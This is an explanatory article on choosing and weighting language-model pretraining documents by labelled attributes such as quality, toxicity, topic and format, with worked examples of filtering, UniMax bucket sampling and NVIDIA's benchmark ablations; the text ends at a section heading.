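# Choosing and Weighting Pretraining Documents by Their Attributes, and Whether It Improves Language Models

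## What are document attributes, and how can they change what a model learns from?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much of what looks like reasoning. The training text limits what it can learn, and a model trained on almost no legal text will know almost no law, so developers choose the text with some care. One family of methods labels each document by quality, toxicity, topic, format or source, and uses the labels to decide which documents go into training and how often.

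Most of the raw material for pretraining comes from the open web, much of it through Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly downloads web pages and gives the archives away. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Little of that is readable prose. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the raw pages from the August crawl take up 85 tebibytes when compressed, and the text extracted from them takes up less than 6. Only 0.7 billion of that crawl's 2.14 billion page addresses were new, so a developer who combines several years of crawls collects many of the same pages repeatedly.

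Developers often can't train on every document in the pool (all the documents available before selection) even once, because their token budget is too small. The token budget is the total number of tokens that training will process, and it depends on how much computing the developer can pay for. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, while their filtered Common Crawl text alone came to 410 billion. They also found that lightly filtered crawl text was worse than curated collections, and they cut 45 terabytes of compressed crawl text to 570 gigabytes before training.

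Treating every page equally still favours some kinds of document, because the model trains on whatever mixture the web crawl contains. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA labelled the documents in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots for *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024). Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, and finance, law and science were among the scarcest topics.

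### Attributes and sources

A document attribute is a label or score attached to a whole document. The easiest attribute to assign is the source, such as "Wikipedia" or "Books", because the developer knows where each file came from and doesn't have to examine the text. But every document from the same source gets the same label. Of the roughly 1.2 trillion English tokens that Parmar and colleagues assembled, 889 billion, or nearly three quarters, came from web crawls. Labeling all of that text "web" doesn't distinguish court rulings from recipes or spam.

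The other attributes depend on the document itself, so they vary within a source. Topic is what a page is about, and format is what kind of page it is, such as a tutorial or a forum thread. Quality and toxicity are usually scores. Developers produce these labels with hand-written rules, small classifiers or larger language models, and the labels' names can mislead. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) point out that they have no ground truth for quality or toxicity, and that they use "quality" and "toxic" to describe documents that trigger a particular classifier. Their quality classifier had learned to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, so it may give a good forum post a low score.

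### Three uses, one formula

The simplest use of an attribute is filtering, which drops every document on the wrong side of a chosen threshold. Longpre and colleagues tried four thresholds on a quality score and five on a toxicity score. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of building training sets, keeps the 10% of documents that its classifier scores highest.

Attribute-based sampling is less drastic. The developer divides the pool into buckets of documents with the same attribute value and decides what share of the training data each bucket will supply. These shares make up the mixture. The developer can reduce a bucket's share without removing it entirely, or raise it above the bucket's natural share of the pool. Parmar and colleagues built such buckets within each source and across the whole corpus.

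Attributes can also define a target that the selected text should resemble. DSIR (data selection via importance resampling) compares the counts of words and short word sequences in a small reference set with those in the pool, then resamples the pool so that the chosen documents have word statistics like the reference set's. The reference set is usually Wikipedia and books. Parmar and colleagues also tried one made of documents that their classifiers had labelled high in quality and low in toxicity, which used the attributes to guide selection without filtering the pool by them directly.

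All of these are ways of changing the probability that training draws a given document. Write p(d) for the probability of drawing document d from the pool as it stands, a(d) for its attributes, and w for a weight that is zero or positive. The new probability q(d) is then

q(d) ∝ p(d) × w(a(d))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to." After multiplying, the developer divides each product by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged.

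- **Filtering** sets w to 1 for documents that pass the threshold and 0 for the rest. The survivors become more probable, because they now share the whole budget. If a filter keeps a tenth of an evenly sampled pool, each survivor is ten times as likely to turn up as before.
- **Bucket sampling** sets w to the bucket's share in the new mixture divided by its share in the pool. Every document in a bucket gets the same weight.
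- **Target-based selection** sets w to an estimate of how common a document's features are in the target, divided by how common they are in the pool. Here a(d) includes the word counts.

In their survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a more general version in which the probabilities may also change during training, under a fixed token budget. They show that neither filtering nor bucket sampling is a special case of the other. A filter can keep one document and drop another in the same bucket, which bucket weights can't do. But it can't keep both news articles and forum threads while making each article twice as likely to be sampled as each thread, as bucket weights can. Buckets also simplify the problem, because the developer sets a few dozen shares instead of billions of separate probabilities. However, this method treats all documents in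 a bucket alike, so the choice of attribute used to define the buckets matters a lot.

GPT-3 was an early case, and its treatment of Common Crawl fell between a hard filter and sampling weights. Brown and colleagues used a classifier to score each page for its resemblance to curated text. They then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. As Leo Gao explains in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), this amounts to a filter with a random threshold. If the Pareto distribution starts at zero, the chance of keeping a page is (2 − score)^(−α), where a larger α makes the rule stricter. GPT-3 used α = 9, so a page that scored 1 was always kept, a page that scored 0.5 was kept about 2.6% of the time, and a page that scored 0 was kept about once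 in 500. *The Pile* (2021), a public training set, used the same rule and a similar classifier, but with α = 3 to get the amount of text needed. This kept 24% of the crawl documents, whereas α = 9 would have kept 6%.

### What a new mixture does to repetition

Changing the mixture also changes how many times training passes over each document. One full pass over a set of documents is an epoch. For any bucket,

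epochs = share of the mixture × token budget ÷ tokens in the bucket

The table compares three ways to draw 100 billion training tokens from an invented pool of 100 billion tokens, which is divided into three quality buckets. Sampling the pool as it comes uses every document once. The alternatives are to drop the low bucket or to keep all three in a 40/40/20 mixture.

| Bucket | Tokens in pool | Share and epochs, pool as it comes | Share and epochs, low bucket dropped | Share and epochs, new mixture | Weight w in new mixture |
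|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 billion | 10%, 1 | 25%, 2.5 | 40%, 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 30 billion | 30%, 1 | 75%, 2.5 | 40%, 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Low | 60 billion | 60%, 1 | 0%, 0 | 20%, 0.33 | 0.33 |

The filter raises the shares of the high and medium buckets by the same factor. The new mixture concentrates the repetition in the high bucket, where each document now appears four times, and still includes a third of the low bucket once. Repetition depends on the token budget as well as the shares. With 25 billion tokens, the same 40/40/20 mixture would go over the high bucket exactly once. With 400 billion, it would go over those 10 billion tokens sixteen times. A mixture that works well in a short run may therefore involve far more repetition in a long one.

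GPT-3's training mixture also differed from its sources' shares of the available text. Filtered Common Crawl made up about 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the mixture, so training covered less than half of it (0.44 epochs). Wikipedia, at 3 billion tokens, was well under 1% of the available tokens but 3% of the mixture, so training went through it 3.4 times. Brown and colleagues set the weights by which sources they judged to be better, and described this as accepting a little overfitting in exchange for better text.

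### How developers tell whether a choice helped

The standard way to test a data choice is an ablation, in which researchers train models whose recipes differ only in that choice and compare the results. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, altering the age, filtering or composition of the data. Two kinds of measure are common for comparing such models.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and ARC consists of school science questions. Researchers usually report the percentage correct, averaged over several benchmarks. They learn little from a benchmark that is too hard for their models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found that after training on 210 billion tokens, models of 7 billion parameters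 still scored about 26% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text held out of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Perplexity and bits per byte are the same quantity on other scales, and lower is better for all three. Loss shows small improvements that a right-or-wrong score misses. But it also depends on which text the developer holds out, and a model can get better at predicting that text without getting better at answering questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) calls perplexity alone an unreliable indicator of capability.

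Full-sized runs cost too much to repeat for every idea, so developers compare recipes on small trial models and hope the ranking carries over, which it often does. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models trained on 25 corpora to measure how often the better of two corpora at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion. The small models' average scores over 30 benchmarks correctly predicted the better corpus 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scoring the models by the probability they gave to the correct answers, measured in bits per byte, raised the accuracy from 77% to 84% overall, and from 74% to 95% on HellaSwag.

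Training settings can also distort comparisons between datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 125-million-parameter models trained on a well-known web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original corpus gave better results at one learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment), and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one. Using identical settings for both datasets can therefore favour whichever one happens to suit those settings. Wang and colleagues recommend training small trial models with a very small learning rate. Across 23 data recipes, the rankings from trial models trained this way correlated above 0.95 with the rankings from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset.

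Chance also affects a model's scores. Training starts from random parameters and normally shuffles the documents, and a number called the random seed determines both. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their starting parameters. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag, 0.80 on the harder part of ARC and 2.15 on COPA, a reasoning test with only 100 questions. They argue that a new dataset should beat the old one by more than this variation before anyone calls it better.

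An average over many benchmarks is steadier, but it still varies between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter baseline with three seeds. Averaging their ten benchmarks gives 55.9, 55.5 and 56.0, a standard deviation of about 0.24. If that figure is typical, two runs of an identical recipe will differ by half a point or more about one time in eight. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the true odds could be noticeably higher or lower. The result also depends on when the model is scored. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated the benefit of their method in twelve settings, once from the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and once from the average of six checkpoints. The two estimates differed by 0.54 points on average, although the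 direction of the effect never changed.

If a new mixture raises the average by half a percentage point in a single run, the gain may be real, but it could easily have come from the seed or the checkpoint. The evidence is weaker if the developer tried several mixtures and reported the best, since each attempt was another chance to get lucky. Several seeds for each recipe would help, as would gains that recur across model sizes, but few pretraining studies have the budget for much of either. Published gains are sometimes even smaller. In one of Parmar and colleagues' ablations, DSIR with its recommended settings raised the benchmark average from 54.30 to 54.44. That 0.14-point gain is well within the spread Yamaguchi and colleagues found across three seeds, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and benchmarks.

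## How are billions of documents labelled?

A large language model can judge the topic or quality of a web page fairly well, but running one over a whole pretraining corpus is expensive. For *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) paid $13,858 for GPT-4 to label 35,700 documents, or about 39 cents each. They wanted labels for a corpus of 447 billion tokens, split into roughly 437 million documents of 1,024 tokens each. At the same rate, labelling them all with GPT-4 would have cost about $170 million.

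Developers label billions of documents in two steps. First, people or a large model label a sample, usually between tens of thousands and a million documents. Then developers train a much smaller model, the classifier, to reproduce those labels, and use it to label the remaining documents. Peng and colleagues used a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and many others are at least ten times smaller. The classifier learns whatever definition of quality or topic the sample's labels reflect, and it also makes mistakes of its own.

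### Labels from people

Parmar and colleagues had three annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, grade each of 25,000 Common Crawl pages as high, medium or low quality. They included a page in the training set only if at least two annotators agreed on its grade, which removed some of the hardest cases.

High-quality text had to be "grammatically correct, well-written, coherent between sentences and paragraphs", with useful content and no boilerplate (standard text such as menus and cookie notices). Medium-quality text could contain minor errors and jump between topics, as long as more than half of it was useful. Low-quality text was ungrammatical, incoherent or mostly boilerplate. The annotators also had to grade any page with pornographic, profane or toxic content as low quality, however well written it was.

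These definitions are mostly about writing and layout, and none includes accuracy. Because of the rule on toxic text, a filter that removes low-quality pages by this standard also removes some toxic pages, so an experiment on "quality" is partly an experiment on toxicity.

The same annotators sorted the pages into 11 formats, which Parmar and colleagues call types of speech. The team took topic and toxicity labels from existing sources. They then trained a separate classifier for each attribute, starting from DeBERTaV3, a small language model suited to classification.

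| NVIDIA classifier | Source of the training labels | Output | Test against human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 25,000 web pages, three annotators | High, medium or low | 83% accuracy on 23,000 pages |
| Format ("type of speech") | The same pages and annotators | 11 classes | 79.5% accuracy on 23,000 pages |
| Topic ("domain") | 1 million web pages labelled by a Google service, 500,000 Wikipedia articles | 27 classes | 77.9% accuracy on 500 pages |
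| Toxicity | 320,000 examples from two public datasets of toxic comments | Probability from 0 to 1 | AUC of 0.83 on 500 pages |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic page scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Perspective API, a widely used online toxicity scorer, reached 0.85 on the same 500 pages. Parmar and colleagues couldn't use it on the whole crawl because it limits how many requests a user can send. Their topic classifier likewise did about as well as the Google service it learned from, which scored 77.5%, with a difference of two pages out of 500.

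### Labels from a language model

Language models can label far more pages than a few people can. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used two language models to build WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. A bread recipe, for example, has the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial. The team drew up the categories by hand, starting from existing web directories, and revised them after checking a model's labels on sample pages. They merged comment sections and discussion forums into one category because the model was often unsure which of the two a page was.

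The labelling prompt contained the page's text, its web address and a lettered list of categories. Wettig and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter, not just the most likely letter, so the classifier could also learn which pages were borderline. They shuffled the categories for each page because the order of options can affect a language model's answer.

Training a small model to imitate a large one is called distillation, and here it took two stages. The classifiers, with 140 million parameters each, first learned from a million pages labelled by Llama-3.1-8B, which takes relatively little compute to run. They then learned from 80,000 pages labelled by Llama-3.1-405B, which is about fifty times larger. The two-stage schedule helped most where the classifiers were weakest. Without it, accuracy on the worst format fell from 80.5% to 74.1%, while average accuracy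 on formats fell from 91.8% to 90.2%.

The finished classifiers agreed with the 405B model on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. These figures are much higher than NVIDIA's, but the test was easier because Wettig and colleagues counted only pages on which the 405B model was at least 75% confident. This excluded 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. The 405B model's own labels also vary a little. When the categories and examples were in a different order, it repeated its label on 98% of these pages for topic and 97% for format.

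Human labels may be an even less stable standard. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a labelled web corpus of 24 trillion tokens, six people annotated 1,150 documents by subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level, with three people labelling each document. The developers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches. On average, each of the six annotators agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. The models could still be wrong, since people and models can make the same mistake, but the result suggests that one person's labels are noisy and that a classifier is unlikely to match them perfectly.

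FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web text that the company Hugging Face selected for its educational value, using a rater that also learned from a language model. Wettig and colleagues describe the rater as a 110-million-parameter model distilled from Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-70B scored about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. Hugging Face prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that highly technical pages, such as paper abstracts, wouldn't get the top scores. The rater learned to predict these scores, and FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages it rates 3 or higher. A high score therefore means that Llama-3-70B would probably rate the page as useful for teaching schoolchildren, which is a much narrower criterion than "quality".

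### Resemblance to a reference set

A developer can also avoid labelling individual pages by choosing a reference set, a small collection of text that seems good, and training a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. Each page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the reference set. GPT-3's filter worked this way, and so did the filter for *The Pile*. The reference set for *The Pile* was OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted.

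The classifier from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM) was trained on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers for training chat assistants, and from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that these examples are mostly instructions, questions and answers, and contain little prose like that in books or encyclopedias.

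The classifier uses fastText, which scores a page from its individual words and pairs of neighbouring words. This is very fast, but it can't assess reasoning or factual accuracy. Nobody removed the good pages from the random half of the training data. The classifier therefore learned how answers to questions differ from average web text, and some of those differences have little to do with quality.

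*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built in the same way and found that many pages with scores near zero, including a news article, were well formed and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat anything outside the question-and-answer format as low quality.

Figures from Wettig and colleagues partly support this. When they selected pages with the DCLM classifier, news articles fell to 0.4 times their original share of the corpus, while comment sections rose to 1.5 times theirs. But essays, profiles and other long non-fiction rose to 1.7 times their share, and few of those are written as questions and answers. A preference for explanatory or discursive writing in any format might explain the figures better.

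Developers sometimes combine a reference set with labels from a language model. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the DCLM classifier and a second fastText classifier. The second classifier's examples of good text are synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. It approximates a language model's ratings at fastText's speed, but bases its scores only on words and short phrases.

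### What an error rate does to a bucket

The share of pages in a bucket that belong there depends on how common each kind of page is, as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that every 1,000 pages in the invented pool from the previous section include 100 of high quality, 300 of medium and 600 of low. The classifier is right 83% of the time in every class, and its mistakes fall equally on the other two classes. The high bucket then receives 83 high-quality pages, about 26 medium ones and 51 low ones, so only 52% of it is high quality, even though the classifier is 83% accurate.

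That is probably too pessimistic, because a classifier is more likely to confuse neighbouring grades than to mistake a terrible page for an excellent one. If low-quality pages never reach the high bucket, its purity rises to 76%. The low bucket is about 94% to 95% pure under either assumption because low-quality pages are so common.

A developer who repeats the high-quality bucket four times also repeats the pages that were put there by mistake, while good pages mislabelled into other buckets appear less often than they should. Experiments with such buckets therefore probably understate the effect that perfect labels would have.

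Combining attributes increases the chance that a page has at least one wrong label. If NVIDIA's quality and topic classifiers make independent mistakes, both labels will be correct on about 65% of pages. With the format label added, all three will be correct on 51%. The mistakes probably overlap, since a garbled page is hard to classify by any attribute, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

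Rare attributes are especially difficult to label. Suppose one page in twenty is toxic, and the scores of toxic and harmless pages follow bell curves of equal width. If the classifier has an AUC of 0.83, a threshold that catches three quarters of the toxic pages also flags a quarter of the harmless ones. Only about one flagged page in seven would be toxic. A stricter threshold would raise that share, but it would also miss more toxic pages.

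A quality classifier can have high accuracy even if it finds no high-quality pages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which covers Arabic data, reports that two fastText quality classifiers had high accuracy on one group of test pages but an F1 score of zero. F1 combines the share of pages labelled high-quality that really are with the share of high-quality pages that the classifier finds, so a score of zero means that neither classifier correctly identified any. If nearly all the pages in a test are poor, a classifier can get high accuracy by labelling every page as poor.

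### From one score to many labels

Even an accurate quality score combines several properties into one number. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal analysis, which may contain careful reasoning but score low for educational value because it wasn't written to teach. A page with a high educational score may be outdated or promotional. With a separate label for each property, a developer can decide after labelling which ones matter.

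DataMan gives each document 14 quality ratings and one of 15 topics. To find the criteria, Peng and colleagues took the documents in the top and bottom 2% by perplexity and asked GPT-4 to explain what made them unusual. After several rounds they had 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality and semantic density, and they added an overall score. GPT-4 then rated each document in a sample from 1 to 5 on all 14. They had it rate documents individually rather than compare them in pairs, partly because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of documents.

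Peng and colleagues' classifier matched GPT-4's overall score on 81.3% of test documents and its topic on 86%. The evidence that GPT-4's ratings were sound is weaker. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of five human raters over 95% of the time, but on only 20 documents, which the researchers had chosen because they were clearly good or clearly bad. They acknowledge that this check is subjective and hope for a more rigorous one.

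propella-1 is a family of three small language models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that label documents in 57 languages. They record 18 properties for each document. Some are familiar, such as writing quality, educational value and content type. Others are less common in pretraining work, including commercial bias, how quickly the information will go out of date, and whether the page contains personal data. The instructions for these labels run to about 8,000 words. Several of the most advanced large language models applied them to a sample of documents, and the small models learned from the results, so they need only a short prompt. Some of the large models' built-in content filters refused to process offensive pages, and people labelled a small number of those by hand.

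The 4-billion-parameter model takes about 10.3 GPU-hours to label a million documents. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip, here an Nvidia H100. At that speed, DataMan's 437 million documents would take around 4,500 GPU-hours. In one run on 3,936 older chips, Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours.

Idahl and colleagues have published labels for more than three billion documents in English and 14 other European languages, so other developers can reuse them without paying for the annotation again. *Essential-Web v1.0* also provides a large set of public labels. Idahl and colleagues also point to HPLT 3.0, a multilingual web corpus labelled for quality, personal data and register. Register is close to what this reference calls format.

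On a test of 3,000 documents, the largest propella-1 model scored 0.779 for agreement with Google's Gemini-3-Pro, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That beat Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger general-purpose model. But Idahl and colleagues didn't compare the labels with human ones. They warn that propella-1 and Gemini may share biases, in which case high agreement would hide errors they both make. When they released the labels, they hadn't yet tested whether using them to choose documents improves the model trained on those documents.

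They used the labels to inspect Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA web corpus that a group of classifiers had sorted into five quality tiers. They took 10,000 documents from each tier. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average. Even so, the "high" tier included heavy marketing, incomplete pages and text with little information, which a single score had not filtered out.

### What the labels show about the web

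Parmar and colleagues ran their four classifiers over every Common Crawl snapshot up to August 2023. Homepages, news and blogs dominated, while conversations were scarce. Most pages were of medium quality, and a sizeable minority were of low quality. A large majority had a toxicity score below 0.3. High-quality pages were most common in subjects such as science, health and law, and in formats such as explanatory and news articles.

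Adult pages, online communities, boilerplate and a "miscellaneous" format ranked lowest. This is partly because annotators had to put toxic or pornographic pages under "miscellaneous" and grade them as low quality.

A topic's share also depends on how the categories are defined. Finance is among the scarcest topics in NVIDIA's census, which has a separate class for business and industry. WebOrganizer has a single "Finance & Business" topic, the third largest of its 24, at 7.5% of a web corpus. Wettig and colleagues also measured WebOrganizer's topics by tokens in a filtered corpus, while NVIDIA counted pages.

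WebOrganizer's format labels are much more lopsided than its topic labels. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the corpus and product pages 11.5%, while the largest topic, entertainment, makes up only 8.1%. A page's topic is also a poor guide to its format. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap as normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for labels that determine each other, and got about 0.10. They also grouped the pages automatically into 24 clusters by similarity, without predefined categories. The clusters matched the topics moderately well (0.46) but barely reflected the formats (0.13), so a developer who relies on automatic clustering would miss most of the information about format.

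The make-up of a corpus also varies by language and source. Idahl and colleagues compared German text from four collections. They rated 21.4% of documents as excellent in quality in FinePDFs, which comes from PDF files, and 2.4% in FineWeb-2, which comes from web pages. Within FineWeb-2, quality and commercial bias differed considerably among six European languages, although all the text had gone through the same processing. Idahl and colleagues conclude that a single quality threshold may be too strict for one language and too lenient for another.

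NVIDIA's census also showed a conflict between quality and toxicity. The topic "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest share of high-quality pages, but the toxicity classifier also gave many of its pages high scores. Most of these pages are news articles, and Parmar and colleagues infer that they are well-written reports on subjects such as war and protest. The toxicity classifier was trained on online comments, where violent or hateful words often signal abuse, which may be why it flags journalism about violence. NVIDIA's quality annotators had to mark toxic text as low quality, so if the quality classifier rates these reports highly, the two classifiers' criteria for toxicity differ.

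## Does sampling by attribute bucket raise benchmark scores?

Parmar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether labels like these help with sampling. They trained nine models of 2 billion parameters, each on 165 billion tokens from the same five Common Crawl snapshots. They sampled the baseline model's data without using the labels. For each of the other eight, they divided the snapshots into buckets by a single attribute (quality, toxicity, topic or format) and changed the buckets' shares of the training data.

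Each model's score is its average accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-easy and four other benchmarks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in RACE-H it answers reading questions from high-school English exams. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and Winogrande tests whether the model can identify which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

The best mixture used quality buckets and raised the average benchmark score from 56.81 to 57.88. Most of the topic and format mixtures gained about half a point, while the toxicity mixtures lost roughly two to three points. The rule that set each bucket's share doesn't favour good documents over bad ones, so these results are easy to misread.

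### Fine-grained and grouped buckets

Parmar and colleagues defined the buckets in two ways. For fine-grained buckets, they split each of the five snapshots separately, which gave 15 buckets for the three quality grades, 55 for the 11 formats and 135 for the 27 topics. For grouped buckets, they combined the snapshots before splitting, which gave 3, 11 and 27 buckets.

The two versions produce different mixtures only if the snapshots differ. Suppose one snapshot is four times the size of another, and both have the same proportion of high-quality pages. Four fifths of the pages in a grouped high-quality bucket will come from the larger snapshot. If the developer instead makes a high-quality bucket for each snapshot and gives the two equal shares, half the pages will come from each. Fine-grained buckets therefore tend to balance the snapshots as well as the attribute.

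### How UniMax sets the shares

The team set the bucket shares with UniMax, a rule that Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) designed for balancing languages. Their multilingual corpus had about 70 times as much English as Chinese, and far less of many other languages. The usual remedy was temperature sampling, which makes each language's share of the training mixture proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is its share of the pool and τ is a "temperature" that the developer picks. At τ = 1 the shares stay the same, and higher values make them more equal. A common setting, τ = 3.33, reduces the ratio of English to Chinese from 70 to 3.4. But with a budget of a trillion tokens, it also repeats the smallest languages more than 100 times.

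UniMax flattens the mixture with a limit on repetition. The developer chooses a token budget and a maximum number of epochs, N, and then:

1. sorts the buckets from smallest to largest;
2. divides the remaining budget equally among the buckets that don't yet have an allocation;
3. gives the smallest of those buckets this equal share, or N epochs of its text if the equal share would exceed that;
4. subtracts the allocation from the budget and returns to step 2 for the next bucket;
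5. divides every allocation by the total, which turns them into shares.

Parmar and colleagues used N = 2 for their attribute buckets, which limits each bucket to two epochs. Suppose a pool of 420 billion tokens has 20 billion in the low-quality bucket, 300 billion in the medium one and 100 billion in the high one, and the training budget is 165 billion tokens. An equal split would give each bucket 55 billion, but the low bucket reaches its two-epoch limit at 40 billion. The other two buckets split the remaining 125 billion equally, getting 62.5 billion each, well below two epochs of either.

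| Bucket | Tokens in pool | Share of pool | Tokens in training | Share of mixture | Epochs | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 billion | 4.8% | 40 billion | 24.2% | 2 | 5.1 |
| Medium | 300 billion | 71.4% | 62.5 billion | 37.9% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| High | 100 billion | 23.8% | 62.5 billion | 37.9% | 0.63 | 1.6 |

The share of low-quality text rises fivefold, while the share of high-quality text rises by only about 60%. UniMax uses only the sizes of the buckets, so it takes less from the biggest bucket and more from the small ones, whatever their quality. In NVIDIA's census of the web, most pages were of medium quality, so UniMax probably reduced the medium share and raised at least one of the other two, by amounts that depend on the real bucket sizes.

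The mixture also depends on the number of training tokens. With 420 billion, the low bucket would still get 40 billion, or 9.5% of the mixture, and the other two would get 45.2% each. With 840 billion, every bucket would reach its limit of two epochs, and the mixture would match the pool. Parmar and colleagues' results therefore apply to the mixtures UniMax produces at 165 billion tokens, since a longer run with the same buckets and cap would have a less even mixture.

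### The results

| Attribute | Fine-grained buckets | Change from baseline | Grouped buckets | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 57.88 | +1.07 | 57.19 | +0.38 |
| Topic | 57.34 | +0.53 | 57.45 | +0.64 |
| Format | 56.69 | −0.12 | 57.31 | +0.50 |
| Toxicity | 53.62 | −3.19 | 54.99 | −1.82 |

Parmar and colleagues conclude that sampling by quality works better with fine-grained buckets, and that sampling by topic or format works better with grouped ones. For topic, the two versions differ by 0.11 points, which is too little to show which is better.

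Two of the averages in the preprint don't match its per-task scores. The six scores for grouped quality buckets average 56.80, but the preprint reports 57.19. Those for fine-grained toxicity buckets average 52.27, but it reports 53.62. Rounding can't explain these gaps, because the task scores are given to one decimal place, which could shift an average by only about 0.05, so either the averages or the task scores must contain errors. The baseline's task scores average 56.88, slightly above the reported 56.81, and the remaining rows agree to within 0.03.

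The discrepancy matters more for quality than for toxicity. If the task scores are right, the toxicity result, which was already bad, gets worse, but the gain from grouped quality buckets disappears, leaving only the fine-grained run as evidence that sampling by quality helps.

No mixture scored better on every task. The next table gives each model's change from the baseline, in percentage points.

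| Buckets | LAMBADA | ARC-easy | RACE-H | PIQA | Winogrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, fine-grained | +3.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Quality, grouped | +2.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Topic, fine-grained | +2.9 | +4.2 | +0.6 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| Topic, grouped | +0.5 | +3.2 | +1.3 | −1.2 | +1.4 | −1.8 |
| Format, fine-grained | −0.7 | +2.7 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
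| Format, grouped | −0.2 | +3.3 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Toxicity, fine-grained | −8.0 | +1.1 | −2.0 | −3.8 | −2.3 | −12.7 |
| Toxicity, grouped | +0.9 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −3.3 | −4.7 |

The gains from topic and format come almost entirely from ARC-easy. Grouped topic buckets gained 3.2 points on ARC-easy and lost 1.8 on HellaSwag. The five benchmarks other than ARC-easy average 57.0 for grouped topics, 56.8 for grouped formats and 57.0 for the baseline. A likely reason is that ARC-easy consists of science questions and science is one of the scarcest topics on the web, so evening out topics adds a lot of science. If so, the model learned more science without getting better in general, and a different set of benchmarks could have shown no gain or a loss.

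The fine-grained quality mixture improved results more broadly. It gained on four benchmarks and lost almost nothing on the other two, although LAMBADA alone accounted for just over half of the total gain.

### Why the toxicity mixtures did badly

The toxicity experiment probably increased the share of toxic pages in the training data. A large majority of pages in NVIDIA's census had toxicity scores below 0.3, so buckets of high-scoring text would have been small, and UniMax raises the shares of small buckets. The results are therefore probably not evidence that developers should leave toxicity alone, or that removing toxic pages does harm.

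Suppose 5% of the invented pool, or 21 billion tokens, falls in a toxic bucket and the rest in a harmless one. An equal split of the budget would give each bucket 82.5 billion tokens. UniMax would stop at two epochs of the toxic bucket, or 42 billion tokens, which would still make up about a quarter of the training data. This explanation is an inference from how UniMax works, but it fits the results. A model trained on that much abuse and pornography could plausibly lose several points of accuracy.

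The extra text was probably worse in other ways too. Parmar and colleagues found that pages on the most toxic topics (adult content and online communities) were also mostly low quality, so the loss may come partly from bad writing. The runs still suggest that adding a lot of text that the classifier flags as toxic is harmful, but they don't test the effect of removing it.

### Is a one-point gain real?

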